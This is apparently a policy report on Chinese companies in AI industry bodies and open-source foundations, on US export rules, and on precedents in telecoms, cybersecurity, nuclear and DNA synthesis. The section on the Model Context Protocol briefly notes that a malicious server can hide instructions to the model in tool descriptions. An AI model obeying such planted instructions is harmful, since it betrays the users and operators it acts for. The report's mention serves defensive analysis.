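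European law puts more direct pressure on TikTok. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks from their services, and lists prominent markings on realistic synthetic media as one possible measure. The transparency rules in the EU's AI Act apply mainly to companies that make or use AI systems, not to platforms that only distribute the results. TikTok offers its own AI tools, so it can fall under both laws.

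By March 2026, labelling rules had passed or were about to take effect in places including the EU, California, India, South Korea and Vietnam, according to Indicator. These laws may have contributed to the improvement between Indicator's two audits. TikTok got its steering committee seat four months after the second audit, so the seat can't have contributed.

TikTok could have recognised Content Credentials without joining C2PA, because anyone can read the published specification and use the Initiative's free software. Membership gave it a way to influence the standard and discuss problems with the companies whose credentials it had to read.

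Among C2PA's American members, senior status did not guarantee good labelling. Google, Meta and Microsoft were all Steering Members when Indicator ran its second audit. Microsoft's LinkedIn labelled 67 percent of the test posts and Google's YouTube about half, but Meta's Instagram labelled only 15 of 105, or 14 percent. Meta also did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to the output of its own AI website. TikTok, then a General Member, did better than Instagram but worse than LinkedIn and YouTube.

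Claire Leibowicz, who directs the Partnership on AI's work on trust and society, called for "rigorous verification" of companies' labelling in response to Indicator's first audit. The Partnership's framework does not provide for such verification, and C2PA's agreement does not require members to label anything. TikTok became a sponsor of the Partnership a month later, but there is no sign that it agreed to an audit as part of the sponsorship.

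TikTok uses C2PA's standard in its product, so it has clearly reached the third level of achievement, adoption. Indicator's audits are also some evidence of the fourth level, a change in conduct, but they can't show whether membership caused it. Researchers could get closer to an answer by posting identical files from countries with and without labelling laws. If TikTok labelled many more of them where the law required it, legal pressure would be the better explanation.

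## Chinese companies in open-source AI foundations

Open-source foundations give Chinese companies regular formal contact with American frontier developers, which they lack in the main safety bodies. Three Chinese companies sit on the PyTorch Foundation's governing board, including Huawei, which is on the US Entity List. At least four have joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees shared software for AI agents and also includes five of the Frontier Model Forum's six members. Most of the work aims to make software run on more chips and help products work together, but some of it affects security.

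### Paid seats and earned influence

An open-source foundation usually has separate rules for managing its funds and its code. A company can pay for influence over how the funds are used, but its engineers have to earn authority over the code through their work.

The PyTorch Foundation says its governing board decides the budget, which alliances to form and how to expand the membership. Silver members, the tier below Gold, share one board seat for every ten companies, up to three seats. Universities and nonprofits can join free but get no seat.

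Paying members can also get votes on a Technical Advisory Council. Under the PyTorch Foundation's charter, the council coordinates the foundation's projects, which include PyTorch and vLLM, a program for running language models efficiently. Gold members are represented on the council in the same ratio as on the board. The council votes on which new projects to accept, which gives paying members some technical influence.

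Platinum membership does not give a company control over PyTorch's code. Maintainers, each responsible for a part of the software, review proposed changes and decide which to accept. Under PyTorch's published governance rules, they serve as individuals, and no company has a reserved place. Engineers become maintainers by contributing good work. If they change jobs, they keep the position, and their old employer has no right to name a successor. A company that employs many maintainers can therefore have more practical influence than a Platinum member that employs none.

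In the Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026), Huawei's Fred Li said the company works "upstream first", meaning it contributes to the shared code instead of only adapting its own copy. The company helped start a working group on connecting AI chips to PyTorch, and Li said Huawei's Ascend chips had become the first additional platform in PyTorch.

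Li also said that Huawei was still working towards native support, which would give developers the same experience on Ascend as on any other chip. By then Huawei had been on the board for almost three years. The work may take that long anyway, but Huawei doesn't seem to have been able to use its seat to bypass the maintainers.

The list of maintainers kept by PyTorch (2019), last updated in April 2026, has separate entries for AMD, Intel and Apple chips but none for Huawei's or Cambricon's. A general entry covers chips whose supporting code is kept outside PyTorch. The list does not give maintainers' employers, so it can't show how many work for Chinese companies.

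### The membership record since 2018

Chinese companies have been part of the Linux Foundation's AI work from the beginning. When the foundation launched LF Deep Learning, the forerunner of LF AI & Data, in 2018, four of the ten founding members were Chinese (Linux Foundation, 2018). One of them was Baidu, which joined the Partnership on AI seven months later.

| Date | Foundation | Company and tier |
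|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | LF Deep Learning | Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and ZTE, founding members |
| August 2018 | LF Deep Learning | DiDi, member |
| October 2023 | PyTorch Foundation | Huawei, Premier (now called Platinum) |
| February 2026 | Agentic AI Foundation | Huawei and Lenovo, Gold |
| June 2026 | PyTorch Foundation | Alibaba Cloud, Platinum |
| August 2026 | Agentic AI Foundation | Alibaba Group, Gold |
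| September 2026 | PyTorch Foundation | Cambricon, Platinum; Ant Group, Gold |
| October 2026 | Agentic AI Foundation | Ant Group, Gold; Shanghai Droi Technology, Silver |

The ride-hailing company DiDi joined LF Deep Learning together with Intel, Red Hat and two others, according to the Linux Foundation's *LF Deep Learning Foundation Advances Open Source Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Chinese members also contributed software. LF Deep Learning added two projects in August 2018, and TechZone360's *Going Deeper and More Distributed, Linux Introduces Two New Projects* (2018) reported that Tencent and Baidu were leading one of them, Angel, which spreads machine learning across many computers. It is unconfirmed whether DiDi and the four companies that joined with it still belong to LF AI & Data.

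The PyTorch Foundation began with only American companies on its board. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation* (2022) lists them as AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia. Huawei joined a year later. PyTorch Foundation's *Huawei Joins PyTorch* named Li, the head of Huawei's open-source team for computing, as the company's board representative.

The PyTorch Foundation (2026) welcomed Alibaba Cloud as a member in its June newsletter, then announced the other three Chinese members together at its Shanghai conference in September 2026. According to the foundation, Alibaba Cloud's board member is Junhua Wang, a vice president who runs the company's big data and machine learning platforms.

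Chinese companies' three seats do not give them control of the board. In October 2026 the PyTorch Foundation (2026) added three more Platinum members: the cloud companies Nebius and Nscale, and Shopify. If the six founding companies have kept their seats, Chinese companies have at most a quarter of the votes. They also may not vote together, because Huawei and Cambricon sell competing chips.

More than 250 organisations in China contribute to the foundation's projects, according to the Linux Foundation, but only four Chinese companies are known to be dues-paying members.

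The Agentic AI Foundation, launched in December 2025, gives Chinese companies less formal power. TelecomTV's *Linux Foundation announces the formation of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF)* lists its eight Platinum members as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each has a guaranteed board seat. The tier is limited to eight members and is now full, according to the foundation's *Members* page, so no other company can buy such a seat.

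The highest membership tier still open at the Agentic AI Foundation is Gold, which costs $200,000 a year on top of Linux Foundation membership. Gold members can nominate someone for election to a shared board seat. In February, the foundation announced Huawei and Lenovo among 18 new Gold members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), and tech360.tv reported that they were the first Chinese companies to join. Alibaba followed in August, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members, Gaining Major Financial Services Players* (2026).

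By October, when the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced Ant Group's membership, at least 46 organisations had joined at Gold level. No Chinese company is known to have won one of the shared seats. In the same announcement, the foundation also named a US government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as a non-voting associate member, which makes it a fellow member with Huawei.

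### How a company on the Entity List can sit on a board

The US Department of Commerce put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List on 16 May 2019, according to its *Department of Commerce Issues Limited Exemptions on Huawei Products* (2019). Huawei was already a member of the Linux Foundation, which had to decide quickly whether Huawei could stay.

A week later the Linux Foundation (2019) stated that the listing should not affect its communities. Its projects publish their code, and the export rules do not apply to published software. It said the same of collaborating on open-source code, attending meetings and training, and paying membership dues. Projects that use encryption had to tell the US government where their code was, whether or not Huawei took part. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts other open-source projects, reached nearly the same conclusion but referred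 only to "open" meetings.

That difference matters because some meetings are for members only. *Export Restrictions, Membership Organizations and Huawei*, a legal commentary from the same year, took a stricter view than the Linux Foundation. It accepted that Huawei could remain a member and contribute to public repositories, but advised organisations not to let Huawei into private technical discussions or show it drafts or minutes, even if they intended to publish the results later. Organisations could listen to Huawei's staff on any subject, as long as they did not answer the staff's technical questions.

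The Commerce Department's July 2024 exemption settled much of this disagreement for standards work. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and “Standards-Related Activities”* explains that the exemption covers applying and maintaining a standard as well as writing one. It depends on the activity, not the type of organisation, so it can cover a software foundation that writes protocols. The Linux Foundation suggests that participants record their intention to publish, for example in meeting minutes.

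The table applies the foundation's guidance to activities that might involve a listed company.

| Activity | Position under US export rules |
|---|---|
| Voting on a budget or planning a conference | Outside the rules, because no one shares technology |
| Reviewing code in a public repository | Outside the rules, because the code is public |
| Discussing a draft protocol in private | Allowed if the standards exemption covers the technology and the participants intend to publish the protocol |
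| Discussing other unpublished technology in private | May require a licence |

The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* confirms that the rules do not cover business meetings, event planning or marketing. They also do not cover published specifications and hardware designs.

Suppose Huawei's representative attends a PyTorch Foundation board meeting. The representative can vote on next year's conference budget and comment on PyTorch's public plans. But if AMD's representative explains how an unreleased chip works so that the board can decide which hardware to support, AMD may be releasing controlled technology to a listed company. AMD does not intend to publish the design, and the discussion is not about a standard, so neither exemption would clearly help.

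The PyTorch Foundation's board can avoid the legal problem by not discussing chip designs in its meetings. This is easy because maintainers make the technical decisions, mostly in public. That rule limits Huawei's power over the code and also makes its board seat much simpler legally.

Some membership benefits need more care, such as the "early access to technical deliverables in motion" that the PyTorch Foundation advertises, because anything members see before the public does may not yet count as published. The Linux Foundation's *Best Practices for Open Collaboration Communities* warns about this kind of private exchange and advises projects to hold technical discussions in public and publish the outcome of any private ones.

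US export controls can apply to closed products that a company builds with open-source code. The Linux Foundation's *Understanding US export controls with open source projects* (2020) distinguishes these products from the public projects they are based on. An American company can improve PyTorch alongside Huawei, but it may need a licence to send Huawei its own unpublished version. The Linux Foundation notes that other laws may also apply, and the Pentagon keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies.

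If the suspended rule on affiliates of listed companies returns in January 2027, more Chinese companies will face the same restrictions as Huawei. The rules would still not cover published code, so the foundations could probably keep those companies as members.

### What the foundations do for security

Security work at the PyTorch Foundation comes mainly from individual projects. One example is Safetensors, a file format for storing a model's weights that prevents hidden code from running when someone opens a file, as can happen with some older formats. The Linux Foundation names Safetensors among the projects with Chinese contributions, but there is no public count of how many of the 250 organisations worked on it.

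At the Shanghai conference, Ant Group engineers showed how to run AI agents inside isolated environments using two existing open-source tools, Kubernetes Agent Sandbox and Kata Containers. The isolation limits the damage an agent can do if it makes a mistake or an attacker takes control of it. The talk is evidence that a Chinese member is working on agent security and explaining its methods to others, but not that any other company has adopted them.

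The Agentic AI Foundation is more directly connected to safety because it governs the protocols that agents use to act. Its best-known project is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created to connect AI models to outside tools and data. An application that uses MCP gets a list of tools from a server, such as one for an office calendar. The model then chooses a tool and supplies the inputs, and the server carries out the request and returns the result.

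In this exchange, the server may act without checking who authorised the request, or a malicious server may hide instructions to the model in a tool's description. A good protocol can require servers to check permissions and make it easier to trace who asked for what, but it can't ensure that the model uses its permissions sensibly. For example, an agent allowed to send email can still send a harmful message.

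Mazin Gilbert, the foundation's executive director, said members were asking how agents prove their identity, how others can verify their actions and who is accountable for them. EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026) reports that the foundation accepted four new projects in October, one of them for running agents' tasks in isolation. The foundation's members include the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

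Chinese members have so far described their plans only in general terms. The most relevant contribution came from Ant Group, which offered its experience with agents that carry out tasks across different systems with the user's authorisation. Huawei said that agents were central to many of its products and that collaboration would produce innovation. Lenovo wanted agents to move "securely, and responsibly" between devices. None of these companies is known to have written a security requirement in MCP.

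Some of these companies are also working on agent rules in China. On 4 November 2026, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were among 20 organisations that launched a voluntary convention on AI agents, led by CAICT, the state research institute that also runs China's AI safety benchmark. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight aims, including trust between agents, stronger security and protection of users' data. Huawei and Alibaba now belong to both groups, so their engineers could help keep Chinese and international protocols compatible, but the companies could also end up supporting different rules in each market.

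### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 to build and share open tools for AI safety and security. Unlike the PyTorch Foundation, the alliance is therefore an industry safety body by its stated purpose. According to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, members will use open technologies to fix and disclose software vulnerabilities, building on earlier security work at the Linux Foundation.

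No Chinese company is known to have joined the Open Secure AI Alliance. w.media's *Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) names 21 founding members, all based in North America or Europe, including Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. The article also mentions several AI research organisations without naming them.

At least 11 of the 21, including Microsoft, Cisco, IBM and SAP, also belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, alongside Huawei and Alibaba. A general refusal to join organisations that have Chinese members therefore can't explain the alliance's membership. It is not publicly known whether any Chinese company asked to join the alliance or was invited.

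The alliance's political aims may have made Chinese members less welcome. Axios' *Big tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that the alliance wanted regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". The alliance launched three days after NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter supporting open-weight AI (models whose weights anyone can download). American companies would probably find it harder to persuade the US government that open models strengthen American security if Chinese developers joined the campaign.

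The absence of Chinese companies matters in practice because Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most widely used open-weight models in the world, and an alliance that wants to make open models safer has good reason to work with the people who train them. Chinese developers have no known part in deciding which problems the alliance works on, though they can still use what it publishes. For example, NVIDIA contributed NOOA, a framework for testing, tracing and auditing AI agents, and made it available for general use, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026).

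### Commercial membership and shared fixes

Sceptics can reasonably object that companies join these foundations for business reasons that have little to do with safety. Huawei and Cambricon need PyTorch to work well on their chips, because developers who use PyTorch will be reluctant to switch to hardware on which it runs badly. Futurum Group's *PyTorch Foundation Deepens Chinese AI Ecosystem Ties* analysed the September memberships in business terms, describing PyTorch as a link between Chinese hardware and global AI development.

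The companies' statements support the objection. In the September announcement, Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei wrote about performance, cost and support for more chips, and none of them mentioned safety. The PyTorch Foundation's member benefits include places on a marketing committee, logo displays and event discounts.

A company's work can make other people safer even if the company doesn't care about safety. For example, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud might find a flaw in vLLM that would let an attacker take over a server, and fix it to protect Alibaba's customers. Once the maintainers accept the fix, everyone who installs the update gets it, including Alibaba's American competitors, who don't have to trust Alibaba's motives because they can read the code.

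The same applies to protocols. If Huawei helped write a better permission check for MCP, American products could adopt it too. A security weakness could spread just as widely, which is a reason to have engineers from many companies review the code.

A security fix to vLLM protects the computer running a model but does not make the model refuse to help with a biological weapon. Developers can still use secure software to train a dangerous system. Better tools also help developers build more capable models, so the foundations could increase some risks while reducing others.

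The Chinese members have reached the third level of achievement, adoption, with the software itself. Alibaba Cloud, for instance, says it has run PyTorch at scale for years. It is harder to tell what level their security work has reached. The membership announcements don't credit any of them with a specific security fix. Researchers could look for one in public repositories, which record who proposed and accepted each change. That would be much easier than tracing the effects of a private warning at the Frontier Model Forum.

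The foundations also offer a precedent for confidential warnings. Some Linux Foundation projects tell known users of their software about a security fix first and announce it publicly later, typically within two weeks. The Linux Foundation concluded in its 2019 statement that export rules allowed this because the projects intended to publish the information. The Commerce Department also issued a temporary licence, initially valid until 19 August 2019, that let companies disclose certain vulnerabilities to Huawei.

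There is no public evidence that Huawei received an early warning through one of these lists. But the statement shows that lawyers and engineers had worked out how a mixed-membership body could share sensitive information for a short time. The Forum could copy this approach for flaws its members can fix quickly and then make public. It would be much less useful for a jailbreak with no reliable fix, or for information about a hacking group, because members might never be able to publish either.

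## Chinese companies in the industry bodies of other sectors

Companies in telecoms, cybersecurity, nuclear power and DNA synthesis, including Chinese ones, were cooperating on standards or safety long before AI developers were. Huawei stayed in the group that writes the 5G standard after the United States put it on the Entity List in 2019, but it lost its place in a forum where security teams warn each other about attacks. Chinese nuclear operators let outside experts review their plants. DNA synthesis companies follow a common procedure for checking orders that requires them to share very little information with each other.

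In these cases, what members share seems to have mattered more than which country they come from. AI safety bodies can copy some of the arrangements, but the Frontier Model Forum's confidential exchange has most of the features that made cooperation difficult elsewhere.

### Huawei and the 5G standard

3GPP, the 3rd Generation Partnership Project, writes the standards that let a phone made by one company work on a network built by another. Companies send engineers to its meetings with technical proposals, the participants argue over which to adopt, and 3GPP publishes the result.

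Huawei was deeply involved in standards organisations by the time of its listing, and the US Department of Commerce later referred to its "pervasive participation" in them. Adrian Scrase, who headed 3GPP's support team, said the group wanted the best technical solutions wherever they came from, according to Fierce Network's *Huawei maintains seat at standards table despite geopolitical woes*. His practical reason for keeping politics out was that a standard takes years to reach the market, and by then a different country may be out of favour.

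The listing caused confusion within weeks. *5G Standards Group Struggles to Balance Tech with Politics* (Dano, 2019) described a 3GPP meeting that June in Newport Beach, California. 3GPP itself had changed nothing, and its spokesman called its approach "business-as-usual", but Intel, Qualcomm and InterDigital had reportedly given their staff guidelines on dealing with Huawei. American companies generally told employees to avoid informal conversations with Huawei's engineers.

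This affected the work because delegates settle many disputes outside the main session. Mike Thelander, an analyst who follows 3GPP closely, reported that Huawei and American companies had stopped talking in hallways and during coffee breaks. He had also heard from a Western phone operator that Huawei did not want to deal with any US citizens on the operator's staff. This second-hand account suggests that the caution was mutual.

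American companies were probably more careful than the law required. A temporary licence allowed them to work with Huawei as far as necessary for 5G standards, but it was due to expire in August, and each company had to decide for itself whether an informal conversation was "necessary".

Some people feared that 3GPP would split. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought the risk of a breakdown was "pretty high", and pointed out that Chinese companies had already seen the technology and could use it without a licence. The industry had been divided before, with rival American, European and Chinese standards for earlier generations of mobile networks. 4G was the first standard on which everyone agreed.

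Standards groups put a similar argument to the Commerce Department. According to RCR Wireless News (2019), several consortia warned that excluding companies with a large share of the market could lead to competing standards and destructive "standards wars". They asked the department to state clearly that open standards work was exempt from the Entity List.

### Five years of changes to the export rules

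The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its position on the consortia's question several times between 2019 and 2024.

| Date | Change | Effect on standards work |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Huawei joins the Entity List, and BIS issues a temporary licence | American companies may work with Huawei on 5G standards |
| August 2019 | BIS removes the 5G clause from the licence | Companies must rely on the exclusion for published information |
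| June 2020 | BIS creates an exemption for Huawei and its listed affiliates | Companies may release low-level technology to them in a standards organisation |
| September 2022 | BIS extends the exemption to other listed companies | It also covers low-level software and some cryptography |
| July 2024 | BIS takes qualifying releases out of the export rules altogether | The exemption applies whichever part of the rules a company is listed under |

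The August 2019 change was especially hard to interpret. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided that the existing rules were enough to allow 5G work. The American National Standards Institute, which coordinates private standards work in the United States, thought this was consistent with its view that open standards meetings had never been under the controls. It had told BIS so in June (ANSI 2019). But BIS's *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities in the Standards*, also issued in August, warned that the exclusion for published information did not cover non-public exchanges. An engineer could safely present a proposal at an open meeting but might break the law by discussing it privately beforehand.

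The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) dealt with this problem for Huawei by creating an exemption. It withdrew the advisory opinion and let American companies share low-level technology with Huawei and 114 foreign affiliates. "Low-level" here means technology that is not on the main US control list or is on it only for anti-terrorism reasons. Wilbur Ross, then Commerce Secretary, presented the rule as a way to get American technology into international standards.

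The exemption left out listed companies other than Huawei, so an American engineer who was allowed to speak to Huawei still had to find out who else was in the room. The Bureau of Industry and Security received 22 relevant comments, most of which said that the uncertainty remained. In response, its *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) extended the exemption to other listed companies and defined it by activity instead of by organisation. This also helped with hallway conversations, because engineers can discuss a draft standard over coffee if their conversation is part of the standards work.

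The 2022 rule still left a gap because its exemption did not cover the provisions under which BIS had added more than 400 organisations to the Entity List since June 2020. One commenter expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend. BIS closed the gap with a new rule in July 2024 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

BIS asked in 2022 whether the exemption was adequate for AI, among other fields, and the current version is not limited to any industry. American engineers could therefore work with Huawei on a standard for reporting AI incidents on much the same legal terms as on 5G.

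Huawei's position in 3GPP survived mainly because American companies also needed the standard. If those companies had stayed away, 3GPP would probably have continued with fewer American proposals, and the companies would have had to build products to a standard their competitors had written. AI developers have no comparable need for a common safety standard, because a chatbot from OpenAI works whether or not DeepSeek has tested its own models for dangerous capabilities.

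### Huawei's suspension from FIRST

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) is the closest precedent for the Frontier Model Forum's information sharing. Its members are the teams that deal with cyberattacks at companies, governments and universities. FIRST describes itself as a trusted forum for "confidential interactions", with secure channels for sharing information among all members.

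Huawei says its product security team joined FIRST, a global cybersecurity forum, in 2010. By 2019 FIRST had 492 teams in 92 countries, according to FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei*. TechNode (2019) named Alibaba as a member alongside Apple, Cisco and Google. American and Chinese companies had therefore belonged to the same confidential network for about nine years.

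FIRST suspended Huawei in September 2019, citing changes to US export rules. It did not accuse Huawei of leaking or misusing anything. The Council on Foreign Relations (2019) explained that it was unclear whether sharing information within FIRST counted as a restricted export of technology. FIRST said it regretted the decision, still wanted companies such as Huawei to be able to take part, and would work with Huawei and BIS to address the problem.

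Huawei immediately lost access to the special interest groups, where members discuss threats in detail, and to an automated system for sharing information about malware. According to a Wall Street Journal report that FierceTelecom summarised, the suspension could also make it harder for Huawei to fix flaws in its own products. That would affect the people and phone companies using its equipment, including some in the United States.

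The suspension was supposed to be temporary but seems to have become permanent. A directory kept by TF-CSIRT, a European network of security teams, lists Huawei as "No Member since 02 Sep 2019" in an entry last changed in November 2025. TF-CSIRT itself declined to accredit Huawei's team in August 2020 and again in December 2024, although the entry gives no reasons. But since January 2021, Huawei's team has been a full member of AfricaCERT and OIC-CERT, which connect response teams in Africa and in Muslim-majority countries.

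FIRST kept growing without Huawei. Knowles (2025), in *Zyxel joins FIRST, boosting global product security role*, put its membership at 830 teams in 113 countries. This growth shows that the suspension did not put off new members, but nobody appears to have measured whether the remaining members missed warnings that Huawei would have sent.

Freshfields' *US Bans Exports to Huawei and Announces Broader Transaction Review Program* (2019) described a temporary licence that allowed certain vulnerabilities to be disclosed to Huawei. The licence was still in force when FIRST suspended the company. The Bureau of Industry and Security let it expire in August 2020, but decided to keep one provision, the one for vulnerability disclosure, in some form. The bureau's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) called the comments in favour of that provision "particularly persuasive".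 One commenter had argued that security is only as strong as its weakest link, and that finding flaws, writing patches and testing them required Huawei's cooperation.

The permanent version is too narrow for a body like FIRST. According to White & Case's *BIS Issues Rules on the Scope of Entity List Restrictions*, it covers information about flaws in items that Huawei owns, possesses or controls. An American engineer can therefore tell Huawei about a flaw in a Huawei router, but might need a licence to share with it unpublished technical details of a flaw in a product that Huawei neither makes nor uses. FIRST's members exchange both kinds of information, along with warnings about attackers, and cannot easily sort every message before sending it.

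The later exemption for standards did not solve this problem either. One organisation complained, in comments that BIS summarised in 2024, that it was missing urgent information about incidents, threats and vulnerabilities because sharing it did not count as standards work. BIS acknowledged the security risk but kept the exemption tied to standards. Five years after the suspension, American companies had a clear legal route for working with Huawei on 5G but not for exchanging confidential warnings with it.

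IEEE, the American engineering association that publishes many of the field's journals and standards, also restricted Huawei in 2019 but eased the restrictions within days. In a statement of 22 May, IEEE (2019) said that people from listed organisations could not take part in non-public technical discussions. It also stopped Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals, which led Chinese scientists to protest. On 2 June, after the Commerce Department had clarified how the rules applied to publishing, IEEE replaced the statement and let Huawei's staff review papers again.

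IEEE could reverse its decision quickly because its reviewers read papers intended for publication, whereas FIRST's members often want to keep their information from spreading. Other organisations differed in a similar way. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards mostly in public, saw no need to change its practices, according to its *Compliance with Recent U.S. Export Regulations* (2019). The SD Association, which sets standards for memory cards, cut off Huawei's access to members-only information, CEO Update reported in *Tech group lifts ban on Chinese company Huawei*.

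FIRST's experience suggests that a confidential body can include Chinese companies but may have to remove one at short notice if the US government lists it. The Frontier Model Forum would run the same risk if it admitted an unlisted Chinese developer. If the developer were later listed, it could lose access to warnings its safety staff had come to rely on, but would still know every jailbreak the other members had already shared.

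### How nuclear operators review each other's plants

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe and damaged public confidence in nuclear power in other countries. An operator in Britain or Japan could lose its business because of a Soviet accident, even if it ran its own reactors safely.

This gave companies on both sides of the Cold War a reason to examine each other's plants, and they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow on 15 May 1989. Walter Marshall, chairman of Britain's largest electricity company, and Nikolai Lukonin, the Soviet minister of atomic energy, hosted the meeting. About 140 delegates from 29 countries signed the charter, according to the encyclopedia article *World Association of Nuclear Operators*.

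WANO's main tool is the peer review, which works roughly as follows:

1. A team of experts from outside the operator's organisation examines how it runs the plant. WANO's *2014 Year-End Highlights Report* describes the yardstick as "standards of excellence", which is more demanding than asking whether the plant obeys the law.
2. The team writes a report on the plant's strengths and the areas where it should improve. WANO gives the report to the operator and does not publish it.
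3. The reviewers follow up after about two years to see what has changed.
4. A new review takes place about four years after the last one, an interval that WANO adopted as its aim after the accident at Fukushima in Japan in 2011.

Confidentiality encourages staff to be honest. A shift supervisor is more likely to admit that workers skip a tedious check if the admission will not appear in a newspaper. But confidentiality also keeps outsiders from learning whether a plant had serious problems or whether the operator fixed them.

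Chinese nuclear operators take part fully in the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Nuclear Engineering International lists four Chinese operators among WANO's members: China Huaneng Group, China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), State Power Investment Corporation and China General Nuclear Power Corporation. WANO also reviews new reactors before they start up. At Tianwan 6, in Jiangsu province, the pandemic prevented WANO's experts from travelling, so they took part remotely while a local team inspected the site, according to World Nuclear News' *Pre-startup peer review conducted remotely at Chinese reactor*. The experts had to depend more than usual on what the local team showed them.

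China has also become more important within WANO. The organisation has its head office in London, and it had regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo when its members voted to add an office in Shanghai. World Nuclear News' *WANO to open branch office in China* reported that the aim was to serve operators in the region where nuclear power was growing fastest. The office opened in November 2021, according to WANO's *Year-End Highlights Report 2021*, and the plan included a later vote on making it a full regional centre.

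There is less public evidence that the reviews make plants safer. Chinese operators publicise their results on WANO's composite index, which combines several measures of a reactor's performance. In China Daily's *19 CNNC nuclear power units anticipated to achieve full marks* (2022), CNNC reported an average of 99.51 out of 100 for 22 reactors and expected full marks for 19 of them.

These scores show that CNNC cares about its standing with other operators, but they are poor evidence that peer review works. The index measures how reactors perform, not what the reviewers changed, so CNNC's reactors might have scored just as well without any visits. The index also can't show much further improvement when nearly every reactor is at the top of the scale.

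WANO membership does not guarantee that an operator will avoid disaster, since Tokyo Electric Power Company, which operated the Fukushima plant, was a member. Neither a single accident nor a high score is enough to judge whether peer review works.

Researchers could get better evidence from the timing of the reviews. Plants have them on a regular cycle, so researchers could compare unplanned shutdowns and safety incidents just before and just after each visit, with plants not due for a visit as a control group. They would also need the confidential reports to check whether any improvement was in the areas the reviewers had criticised.

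WANO has clearly reached the third level of achievement, adoption, because Chinese operators use its reviews when they start up and run reactors. It has plausibly reached the fourth level, measured change, but this is hard to establish from public information.

### How DNA companies screen orders

DNA synthesis companies make DNA to order. A researcher sends a sequence, the string of letters that describes the DNA, and the company makes the DNA and ships it. Most orders are for ordinary research, but someone could try to order the genes of a dangerous virus.

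Five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009 to reduce this risk. They estimated that they had about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. The IGSC had 23 members by 2022, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) from EBRC, an American research consortium.

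GenScript, one of the consortium's five founders, is the best-documented member with strong links to China. It is disputable whether GenScript is a Chinese company, because it started in New Jersey but does much of its manufacturing in Nanjing. It supported the consortium's creation through its American business. It is unconfirmed how many of the 23 members in 2022 had their headquarters or controlling parent in mainland China, so the consortium is weaker evidence about Chinese participation than WANO is.

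All members agree to the same protocol, which has five parts:

- **Sequence screening:** compare the complete sequence of every gene order with the consortium's database of regulated pathogens and at least one international reference database.
- **Customer screening:** check who is placing the order.
- **Record keeping:** keep information about orders.
- **Refusal and reporting:** turn down orders that fail the checks, and report them where necessary.
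- **Compliance:** follow the laws that apply to the product and the customer.

The consortium has maintained the protocol for years. In 2018 it published an updated version designed to help companies meet US government guidance and other international standards (IGSC, 2018).

Screening takes time and sometimes loses a company an order, so a company that screened alone could lose business to a cheaper or less careful competitor. A common protocol reduces this disadvantage. GenScript's Nick Yan argued in the founding announcement that real gains in biosecurity required companies to harmonise their screening. The announcement is still on the website of ATUM, the current name of the founder DNA2.0.

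The protocol also requires little trust between the companies, because each one checks its own orders. GenScript and an American competitor do not need to see each other's customer lists, and if one member turns out to be careless, the others have not given it any secrets.

However, they may not find out that it is careless. Applicants must show that they can screen orders, but EBRC found that members are never retested, so a company could pass the entry test and then let its screening deteriorate. The consortium also has no control over companies that never joined. If a member refuses an order, the customer can try a company that doesn't screen.

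The consortium has reached the second level, joint output, and the entry test is some evidence that it has reached the third. It is less certain how consistently members follow the protocol, and the consortium's announcements do not show whether dangerous orders have become less likely to succeed.

AI developers could copy this arrangement fairly easily. American and Chinese companies could agree to run the same tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing a model, without exchanging jailbreaks. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a failure. A DNA company can compare an order with the known sequence of a virus, although some sequences need expert judgement. AI developers have no equivalent reference, because a harmful answer can take many forms and the same explanation of a software flaw may help a defender or an attacker.

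### How well the comparisons fit AI

The table compares the four bodies with the Frontier Model Forum on the features that most affect whether companies can cooperate. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Body | Secrecy of shared information | Rivalry between members | Military or intelligence value | Shared harm from an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3GPP | Low | High | Moderate | Low |
| FIRST | High | Mixed | High | Moderate |
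| WANO | High | Low | Low | High |
| Gene synthesis consortium | Low | High | Moderate | High |
| Frontier Model Forum | High | High | High | Uncertain |

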